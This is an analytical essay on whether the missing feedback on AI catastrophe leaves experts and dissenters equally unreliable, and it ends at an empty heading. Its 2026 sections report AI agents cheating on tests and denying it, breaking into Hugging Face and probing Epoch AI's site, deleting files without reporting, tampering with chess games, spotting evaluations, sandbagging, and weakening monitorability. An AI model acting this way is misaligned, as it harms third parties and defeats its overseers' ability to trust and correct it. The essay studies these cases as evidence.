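# Whether the absence of feedback on AI catastrophe weakens experts and dissenters equally

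## The argument that without feedback nobody is an expert

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. AI researchers, professional forecasters and amateurs have produced widely different estimates. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants put probabilities on threats to human survival and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 0.38%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) cite these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and add that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or higher, while another quarter gave 0.25% or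 lower.

Suppose someone's credence (their degree of belief, stated as a probability) in an AI catastrophe is either 40% or one in a million, and they know that most AI researchers, including safety specialists, disagree. Should they defer to those researchers? To defer is to move one's credence toward someone else's because they hold it, whatever one thinks of their argument.

People are often advised to trust their own judgment over that of experts only where they can quickly find out who was right. Nobody can quickly find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so this advice seems to favour deferring to the experts. But the experts don't get that feedback either, and some people conclude that they have no advantage on this question that would justify deferring to them. This is the parity argument, and it assumes that expertise requires feedback.

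### Why expertise needs feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had spent his studying professionals whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that two conditions must both hold before anyone should trust a professional's intuition.

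The first is an environment of high validity, meaning one with stable relationships between cues that a person could in principle identify and the events that follow. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal". Both rest on Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory from earlier cases, and that memory supplies the answer. If there are no reliable cues, or if the person never had the chance to connect them with outcomes, there is nothing to recognise. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good bets often lose, but skill at spotting them improves with practice.

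Firefighters meet both conditions. Klein and his colleagues expected fire commanders to compare two options, but found that they usually came up with only one, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they foresaw no problems. They drew on patterns learned over more than a decade of real and imagined fires. A building about to collapse very likely shows early signs, and a commander who misreads them soon learns of the mistake. The same commander has much less to rely on in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding in some unexpected way, because even if there are cues, nobody has had practice reading them.

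Long-range political forecasters are worse off. Philip Tetlock studied them for many years and found that highly educated, experienced specialists did no better at long-term forecasts of political events than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment rather than to the specialists' stupidity, because they think large-scale history is too complex to forecast. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. They class such forecasts, along with predictions of individual stock prices, as having close to zero validity, so practice cannot help because there is almost nothing to learn.

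The same article says that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that people are good at some tasks within their profession and poor at others. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable and much less so on signs of fraud. The article adds that people are bad at noticing where their own skill stops. Intelligence analysts and finance professionals get ample feedback on short-term judgments, but news of their long-term failures is late, rare and ambiguous, so confidence justified by the first kind of task can carry over to the second. An AI researcher could easily be in that position, getting results from a training run in days or weeks but never having had any from a catastrophe. More encouragingly, the weather forecasters and engineers Klein knew tended to refuse questions outside their competence.

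Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise emerges only where the task is predictable and feedback is immediate and accurate. James Shanteau's earlier list of favourable task features contributed to this consensus. They also argue that expertise should be defined by superior performance that a person can reproduce, because an astrologer may reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour without any of the predictions matching reality. By that standard, nobody has yet shown expertise in predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe, however well they argue.

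Kahneman and Klein were asking when to trust a professional's *intuition*. Their two conditions do not settle whether a professional deserves a hearing for some other reason, such as knowing how the systems work.

### Feedback as a licence to disagree

Feedback also matters to the outsider, because a person who can easily test a hunch has less need to ask whether they are entitled to it. The best-known examples come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn about AI. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) attacks an attitude he calls modesty, the view that you cannot expect to do better than the usual practice because you might be deluding yourself about your own ability.

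Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. Spending an hour a day in front of a small light box had not helped her, but a sunny stay in Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that the next step was more light, and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home at a cost of about $600. He found no published study of the idea. A modest person would have taken that as a warning, on the assumption that doctors would know about the treatment if it worked. Yudkowsky thought it was easier to try it than to agonise over it. He reports that her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

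This feedback was quick and good enough for the household's purposes, but it came from one patient with no comparison, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others. The book led to a proper test. In *Paper is published*, a forum post announcing the results, one of the researchers thanked him for inspiring the study and helping to find the money. *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which randomly assigned patients to four weeks of either a very bright room for at least six hours a day or a standard light box for half an hour a day. Sixty-two people started treatment, and both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. The bulbs may well have helped one person, but the trial gave no sign that doctors in general had been missing a better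 treatment.

His other main example is the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky believed that the bank was creating too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars. He got this view from economists who blogged, chiefly Scott Sumner, after deciding that they were right and the bank was wrong. A friend objected that macroeconomics has little data and a poor record of prediction. Within a month, a new governor began printing money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that Japan's real economic output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation.

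Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) went back to the official data and found that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession, and that no clear change of trend followed the Bank of Japan's new policy. Nor did Japan reach sustained inflation of 2%, the bank's stated target, until 2022. Barnett does not claim that printing money was a mistake, and Sumner still thinks the policy raised real output, though he finds "trillions" excessive. Informed people can still disagree about the same graphs years later. The results in Japan arrived quickly but were unclear, and Yudkowsky read them as a win. That case is a bigger worry than the light bulbs for anyone who relies on feedback to keep their dissent honest.

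Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky describes times when he or an expert was wrong. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible mass range. Polemics against string theory had given him a low opinion of theoretical physics. The particle turned up in the remaining 10%. He paid, raised his opinion of physicists on related matters such as dark matter and dark energy, and made no more bets of that sort. He also once feared that a girlfriend's lopsided visual disturbances meant a stroke, but they turned out to be her first migraine. In another medical case, a dermatologist treated his dandruff as eczema, without success, and years later he cured it with an antifungal shampoo he found by searching online. He concluded that he should not trust his doctor on important questions without checking, and that he should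 not trust himself either.

He therefore advises people to bet real money on their opinions, look at the results whenever possible, and "update hard" on each success or failure, since one data point is far better than none. He adds that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes much less work than making a discovery. He formed his view of the Bank of Japan by picking a side, as most people who hold a view about AI catastrophe have done.

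From cases like these we can infer a rule, the fast-feedback principle, that people may trust their own judgment against experts where quick, clear results can show who is right. Yudkowsky does not state a rule by that name. His stated method is to look at incentives and ask whether anyone who could correct an error would gain by doing so. The Bank of Japan's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, so on his account it was no great surprise if they got policy wrong, and a person could think so without waiting for results.

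Yudkowsky's discussion of the stock market also shows how the principle can mislead if taken too simply. He defers completely to the market on the relative prices of large companies' shares over the next few months, partly because traders learn of their successes and failures quickly. This feedback has trained them so well that an outsider who tests a hunch should expect to lose. With the light bulbs, results came about as quickly, but as far as he could tell no professional had ever run the test. The principle is therefore best understood as permission to try something and be corrected, without assuming that the person trying will turn out to be right.

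### The parity argument

People can turn the fast-feedback principle against a dissenter on AI. You were entitled to hang up the light bulbs, the objection runs, because by spring you would know. You will not know about AI catastrophe in time to learn anything from it, so you should defer. The parity argument is a reply to this objection. Set out in full, it goes as follows:

1. Experts deserve extra weight on a question only because they have learned from feedback on that question, or on questions very like it.
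2. Nobody has had such feedback on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. So AI experts deserve no extra weight on whether it will.
4. The fast-feedback principle gives a reason to defer on questions one cannot check only if experts deserve extra weight on them.
5. So the fast-feedback principle gives no reason to defer to AI experts about catastrophe.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so rejecting the argument means rejecting premise 1, 2 or 4. The word "only" makes premise 1 stronger than the psychology behind it. Kahneman and Klein made feedback a condition of skilled intuition, which leaves open whether experts might deserve weight on other grounds. Premise 2 is plainly true of the catastrophe itself, but whether it is true of "questions very like it" depends on how similar the questions must be.

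Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of the claim. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable model, or by asking others to trust a record of good judgment. Estimates of the risk from asteroids use the first two, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable past events and no reliable theory for AI extinction. A record in other subjects does not help either. If someone with an excellent record of calling elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should change their estimate of the probability, because the two subjects are too different. They conclude that there is no evidence of *any* forecaster's skill at estimating extinction risk from AI, and that forecasters'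 hunches about it are no "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's".

This argument applies to superforecasters as well as AI researchers. When a good forecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them have happened. As the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, forecasters earn that reliability on questions with short horizons, a history of similar events and a way of correcting course. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 has a long horizon and, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no history of similar events.

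An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, makes the parity claim more bluntly. Its author would trust a physician over an eight-year-old to read a brain scan, but writes that "you may want to assign their judgments of a coming apocalypse equally". The author argues that when a forecast reaches more than a decade ahead and rests on several assumptions, the answer is unknowable rather than merely unknown. The example favors the argument, since a physician has no special knowledge of apocalypses. An AI researcher does know something about AI, and it is harder to say how much that knowledge helps in forecasting an AI catastrophe.

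People who use the parity argument tend to draw one of two conclusions, often without distinguishing them. The first is step 5 itself, that the fast-feedback principle gives no reason to defer. The second is that one may therefore trust oneself. Step 5 removes only one reason for deference, so to justify self-trust one would also have to show that no other reason applies and that one's own judgment is good enough to act on without the experts' help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to the first conclusion but do not draw the second. They consider their own hunches no better than the forecasters' and recommend that governments leave such probabilities out of policy altogether.

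Dissenters can also use the argument whether their estimates of the risk are higher or lower than the experts'. Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* magazine that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that everyone on Earth dies, could use it against the median AI expert's estimate of 3%. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could use the same premises against that estimate.

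## Working out which feedback is missing

Dissenters on either side of the experts need premise 2 of the parity argument, that nobody has had feedback on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe or on very similar questions. The claim about similar questions is doubtful, because researchers now publish results that bear on AI catastrophe almost every week. Feedback can also be missing for several reasons, and some leave people more able to learn than others.

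The *target question* is the one a person wants answered but cannot check, in this case whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. An *adjacent question* is a related one whose answer somebody can check, such as how a model will score on a test next year.

### Why nobody has feedback on the catastrophe itself

An AI catastrophe has not happened yet, it would happen only once, and if it killed everyone, nobody would remain to learn from it.

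Delay is the least serious of these problems. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is continuous, fast and accurate. In an "unkind" environment, feedback is late or inconsistent, and people learn little. In a "wicked" one, feedback is inaccurate, so people come to believe in relationships that do not exist. Having to wait until 2100 makes the environment unkind. But people who expect a catastrophe usually expect other things to happen first, such as models becoming far more capable or starting to evade their operators' controls, and they can check those expectations.

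An AI catastrophe can happen only once, which limits what we can learn about forecasters even after their deadline has passed. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2100, a calmer one gives 3%, and no catastrophe happens. The worried forecaster gave that outcome 60% and the calmer one 97%, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favour the calmer one by 97 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. If they had made the same forecasts on ten independent questions, and none of the ten events had happened, the odds would be about 120 to 1. A century without a catastrophe would do even less to separate a forecast of 3% from a forecast of one in a million, favouring the lower one by about 1.03 to 1.

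A catastrophe would distinguish between these forecasters much better, favoring the more worried one by 13 to 1 in the first pair and 30,000 to 1 in the second, but only if someone survived to compare the forecasts. Many people would survive a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but nobody would survive extinction. So on the question of extinction, people can only ever observe survival, which always counts against whoever was more worried. This makes the test seem biased, and some people have concluded that a record of survival is worthless as evidence.

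### The anthropic shadow

The best-known version of this worry concerns natural disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that scientists who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby supernovae from past frequencies systematically underestimate the disasters that would have left no observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories missing from the record because nobody would have survived to observe them.

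In their main example, each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. People are alive at the end of a period if there was no eruption (probability 0.5) or if they survived one (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Eruptions therefore occur in 0.05 out of 0.55, or one in eleven, of the periods that people survive. Survivors who study the rocks would find an eruption in roughly one period in eleven, although the true chance is one in two, 5.5 times higher.

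If this carries over to AI, someone who puts the risk at 40% can dismiss the fact that AI has not killed everyone so far by arguing that nobody would have survived to observe anything else.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that the arithmetic is right but the conclusion is wrong. Thomas explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the factor of 5.5 applies to predicting the frequency in the record when the true chance is already known, whereas survivors know the frequency and need to estimate the chance from it.

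Thomas imagines Jack, who lives after a very long run of generations and finds that eruptions preceded one in eleven of them. If Jack first learns only that life has survived this long, he should conclude that eruptions are very rare, because frequent ones would probably have killed everyone. When he then learns the one-in-eleven figure, he should raise his estimate sharply. The two shifts cancel, and he ends up close to one in eleven. In Thomas's view, Ćirković and his co-authors account for the upward shift but overlook the downward one, like a doctor who interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

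The cancellation is easy to see in symbols. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption before each generation and *q* the chance that life survives one. The probability of a particular history with *k* eruptions in *n* generations, none of them fatal, is

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The last factor accounts for humanity's luck in surviving. It doesn't contain *p*, so it doesn't affect which value of *p* fits best. The rest is the standard expression for *k* heads in *n* coin flips, which is highest when *p* equals *k*/*n*, the frequency in the record.

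Thomas also imagines Jill, Jack's counterpart on Mars, whose existence does not depend on Earth's survival. Jill could have seen a dead planet through a telescope but sees a living one, so she can obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. The only difference is that he could not have observed a dead Earth, and Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, regardless of what evidence they might have had.

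The opposite intuition probably comes from cases like Sarah's. She fishes with a net full of six-inch holes, so she catches only big fish and learns nothing about small ones. But the size of the holes is unrelated to what lives in the pond, whereas whether Jack is alive depends heavily on how often volcanoes kill everyone.

Thomas's argument depends on a choice philosophers dispute, about what a person should believe before learning which of the world's inhabitants they are. On some views, finding out shifts probability toward worlds with fewer people. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule that credences should match known chances, and expects others to object. The ordinary rule seems safer, since without it the odds of a coin flip could depend on how many people the result would bring into existence.

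So survival is evidence about AI risk too, but weak evidence. Jack can be confident because his record is very long. Thomas also discusses the 200,000 years that humans have existed. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant *μ*, the probability of lasting *t* years is e^(−μt), and 200,000 years of survival supports a yearly risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of seven in 100,000. We have lived with capable AI agents for only three years. The probability of surviving those years is 0.73 if the yearly risk is 10%, and 0.997 if it is 0.1%. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.4 to 1, and even that is generous, because the worry is mostly about systems more powerful than those of the past three years. Because the record is so short, it gives experts and dissenters equally weak evidence.

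### How capable models are

Feedback, like expertise, varies from task to task within a field, and AI researchers get a steady supply of answers to adjacent questions.

The most closely watched of these is how long a task an AI model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled human. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators then fit a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and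 public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Forecasts of AI capabilities can get feedback within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours, made when the best measured model stood at about five. A month later, a new model's estimate was about 12, and the author decided that the forecast had been too low. The November figure came out close to 24, but on different tasks, so even this forecast can't be scored cleanly. We would need separate evidence to tell whether people who forecast capabilities well are also right about catastrophe.

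The growth trend in METR's AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites a model whose horizon estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

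It is also unclear what a longer horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing measure has equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, and without them nobody can tell whether capability itself is growing exponentially. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

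METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results bear on catastrophe because, in one common scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than anyone can supervise, which would require judgment as well as coding.

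Feedback on whether that process has begun has reached people unevenly. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and Newsroom America reports that the speedup may be a factor of two. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it. Still, people inside the company and a few evaluators have now learned something about an important adjacent question that everyone else must take on trust, so it is wrong to say that nobody has any feedback.

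### How models behave

A highly capable model might be harmless, so the results on behaviour bear more directly on catastrophe. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly or does something off-limits to reach its goal. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

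OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon came out on November 18, so anyone who had guessed its cheating rate could check the guess about two weeks later.

Other tests are less reassuring. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

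A related question is whether people would notice misbehaviour outside a test. Developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening in several properties that make this monitoring work. If a model's written reasoning stopped matching its actions, a monitor that relied on that reasoning would give quick but false feedback. Waters and Gobet call an environment with such feedback "wicked".

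Reports from ordinary users are far more plentiful. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents, taken from public posts. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports. People also seldom post about agents that behave well, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

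### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. They were trying to find the answers to the evaluation, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They had communicated and worked together beforehand (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). METR investigated their behaviour and reasoning in August, and AISI then disclosed an incident of its own. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents running on both Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online. In October, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation (a test of whether models behave as intended) probed the website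 of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

This gave the people running such tests feedback in the full sense. AISI made a mistake, found out quickly and changed its practice, much as Kahneman and Klein's firefighters do. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the organization had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time and reconsidered their design.

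The incidents' implications for catastrophe are much less clear. Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, attribute the hacking to poor security and object to talk of runaway models, which in their view shifts the companies' responsibility onto their products. Someone worried about loss of control will see agents that pursued a goal past the limits of their task. These accounts are compatible, since an agent can exceed its task because somebody failed to secure its environment, but they imply different futures. Better engineering will fix the problem if it was entirely one of security, but if the agents' goals contributed, more capable agents may find ways around the better engineering too. A few incidents cannot settle that, and people on both sides have felt their views were confirmed, as Yudkowsky did with the Bank of Japan.

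### What a clean test result cannot settle

Models increasingly notice when they may be in a test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models might also deliberately underperform on capability tests, a possibility METR raised in its *February 2026 progress report*.

Suppose a trustworthy model would pass a certain test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time. A pass then favours trustworthiness by about 2 to 1. If the dangerous model recognises tests and behaves well in them, and so passes 95% of the time, the same pass favours trustworthiness by only 1.04 to 1. Sarah's fishing net analogy fits this case, though it fits humanity's survival poorly. A pass is weak evidence of trustworthiness if dangerous models pass almost as often, just as an empty net is weak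 evidence that there are no fish if fish can slip through it.

Even a test that no model could recognise would leave a gap, because researchers have only tested systems that people could still switch off. A system with harmful aims has good reason to cooperate while people can stop it, and that reason disappears once they can't. Its behaviour could therefore change just when testing is no longer possible, though nobody knows whether it would. Researchers would expect good behaviour beforehand from both a safe system and a dangerous one that is waiting. Kahneman and Klein's fire commander faces the same difficulty in a burning skyscraper, where long experience of ordinary buildings may not apply.

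### The case for treating small failures as precursors

Many people who work on AI think that small failures are still informative. The headline of Cawley's (2026) report on Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from somebody who holds this view. On this view, small and large failures may have a common cause. If training rewards a model for high scores, and the model learns to get them by any available means, then cheating on a trivial task and seizing resources on an important one are the same habit in different circumstances.

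In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) argues from the order of events. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, had told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat, with nothing at stake. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs. By the summer of 2026, Ward writes, similar behaviour had appeared at three or more AI labs and affected companies that had never agreed to take part. Someone who took the chess results seriously would have been less surprised by the Hugging Face break-in than someone who dismissed them.

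Experimental evidence also supports this. In August 2026 Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, as InternetUA also reported. This is stronger evidence than the sequence of events because it links the small failure to the larger one within the same models.

A sceptic can reply that cheating at chess and breaking into a website are very far from killing billions of people, and that visible failures get fixed. The low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic fit that reply. Their agents were involved in the summer's incidents, and by December their models had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. Perhaps the companies learned from what went wrong, or perhaps their training taught the models to behave better only where somebody might be looking. We can't tell which from the Gray Swan figures, but a fall in serious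 incidents during ordinary use would be some evidence for the first explanation.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Test awareness gives a dangerous model a reason to behave well, so it weakens the evidence from good behaviour, but it does not explain why a model would cheat when it suspects that people are watching. It might explain the cheating if the model took the test for a game in which nothing was real, which is one reason incidents with real victims are stronger evidence. The precursor view is therefore reasonable up to a point. Small failures should raise a person's credence that larger ones are possible, but they do not show how large those could be or whether people would catch them in time.

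Premise 2 is true of the target question but false of many related questions. The table rates the main ones. "Closeness" means how much a clear answer should change a reasonable person's credence in catastrophe, and its ratings are rough judgments.

| Adjacent question | How quickly an answer comes | How clear the answer is | Closeness to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a software task can models complete? | Weeks to months after a model's release | Clear on the trend; the level could be off by a factor of two or more | Low: catastrophe requires capable systems, but capable systems may be harmless |
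| Can models do work that needs judgment? | Months | Moderate, since people must grade the work | Medium |
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Months, and mainly for insiders | Poor: METR could not publish most of the best evidence, and much of it was ambiguous | Medium to high |
| Do agents cheat or exceed their permissions in tests? | Weeks | Good for the test itself, weaker for real use | Medium; a failure counts for more than a pass |
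| Can monitors still catch agents that misbehave? | Before or soon after a model's release | Good in tests, weaker for real use, where nobody can count what the monitors miss | Medium to high: it affects whether people would notice a problem |
| How often do agents misbehave in ordinary use? | Days | Poor: unverified reports and no total to compare them with | Low for most reports, higher for the severe ones |
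| Why do agents under test attack real targets? | Days for the event, weeks or months for an explanation | Fairly clear on what happened, disputed on why | High |

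## What experts and dissenters each keep when feedback is gone

Suppose the adjacent questions didn't help, and neither AI researchers nor dissenters had any feedback on AI catastrophe. The parity argument's conclusion, that neither side has an advantage, would follow only if feedback was the only thing separating them. A doctor, for example, is better than a patient at guessing the diagnosis even while both are waiting for the test result.

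### What a missing record takes away

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends roughly the attitude that Yudkowsky attacks. Lewis, who researches catastrophic biological risks, thinks your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other person who judges the matter equally well. Philosophers call such a person an epistemic peer, and someone better placed to judge an epistemic superior.

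In his main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally reliable and have heard all of each other's reasons. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree except what they think, should settle on 60%. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so he should settle on 60% too. If he moved back toward 80% because the leaves look so convincing to him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since he already relied on them to reach 80%.

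People who dislike this conclusion often point out how badly experts have done. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" A poor record of prediction removes one reason to defer to experts, but unless the dissenter has a better record, the two are only equal in that respect. The experts probably still know more about the subject and have spent longer thinking about it. The same reply works when experts have no record at all. It challenges premise 1 of the parity argument, that experts deserve extra weight *only* because of feedback.

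He replies similarly to people who dismiss experts as biased. Political ideology may distort economists' judgment, but it distorts amateurs' judgment too. Even a bias that affects only the experts may leave them more reliable than amateurs. Drug companies, for example, want trial results that sell the drug, but those results are easier to get if the drug works. And if one group of experts is hopeless, another may take its place. A dissenter who writes off professional philosophers on consciousness still has to explain why intelligent people outside universities, who have also thought about it for years, don't share the dissenter's view either.

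That last reply is harder to apply to AI, because the groups that might count as experts disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's, so the choice of group largely determines the answer. Dissenters will be tempted to choose the group that best supports their own view, whether they put the risk at 40% and favor safety researchers or put it at one in a million and favor someone else. The safest course is to decide who is qualified before looking at their estimates.

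Lewis also suggests believing the experts if they converge and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. AI experts haven't converged, since their answers in the tournament varied widely. His rule is therefore not a reason to simply adopt their median of 3%, but it is a reason to doubt a dissenter who is nearly certain either way.

### Whether experts' knowledge reaches the question

Knowing more about a subject doesn't always help people predict it. Tetlock's political specialists knew far more than newspaper readers and forecast no better. Lewis compares an expert's brain to an atomic clock and a layperson's to a sundial, but people trust atomic clocks because they have tested them. The main dispute is whether what AI researchers know helps them predict catastrophe.

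One relevant kind of knowledge is familiarity with the arguments for expecting a catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Two-thirds of the experts were academics, and about ten were safety researchers. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of the safety term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and of a third for the alignment problem itself, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably.

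(The survey's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%. The detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

So a typical AI researcher may have seen no more of the case for worrying than an interested amateur. That weakens the claim that researchers keep a large advantage in knowledge. The experts who knew the safety terms were also more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

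This evidence is limited. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight that well. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. He also tested whether people knew the vocabulary, which is different from knowing the idea. Fifty-one percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, though most of the sample didn't know the standard term for the reasoning behind that claim.

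It is also unclear whether learning the arguments makes people worry. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to show that the readings had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but people may have worried first and learned the vocabulary later.

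Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with machine learning than the other groups, especially with its harder concepts. Someone deciding whom to defer to is therefore choosing between people who know more about how the systems work and people who know more about how they might go wrong.

### Who ends up in each group

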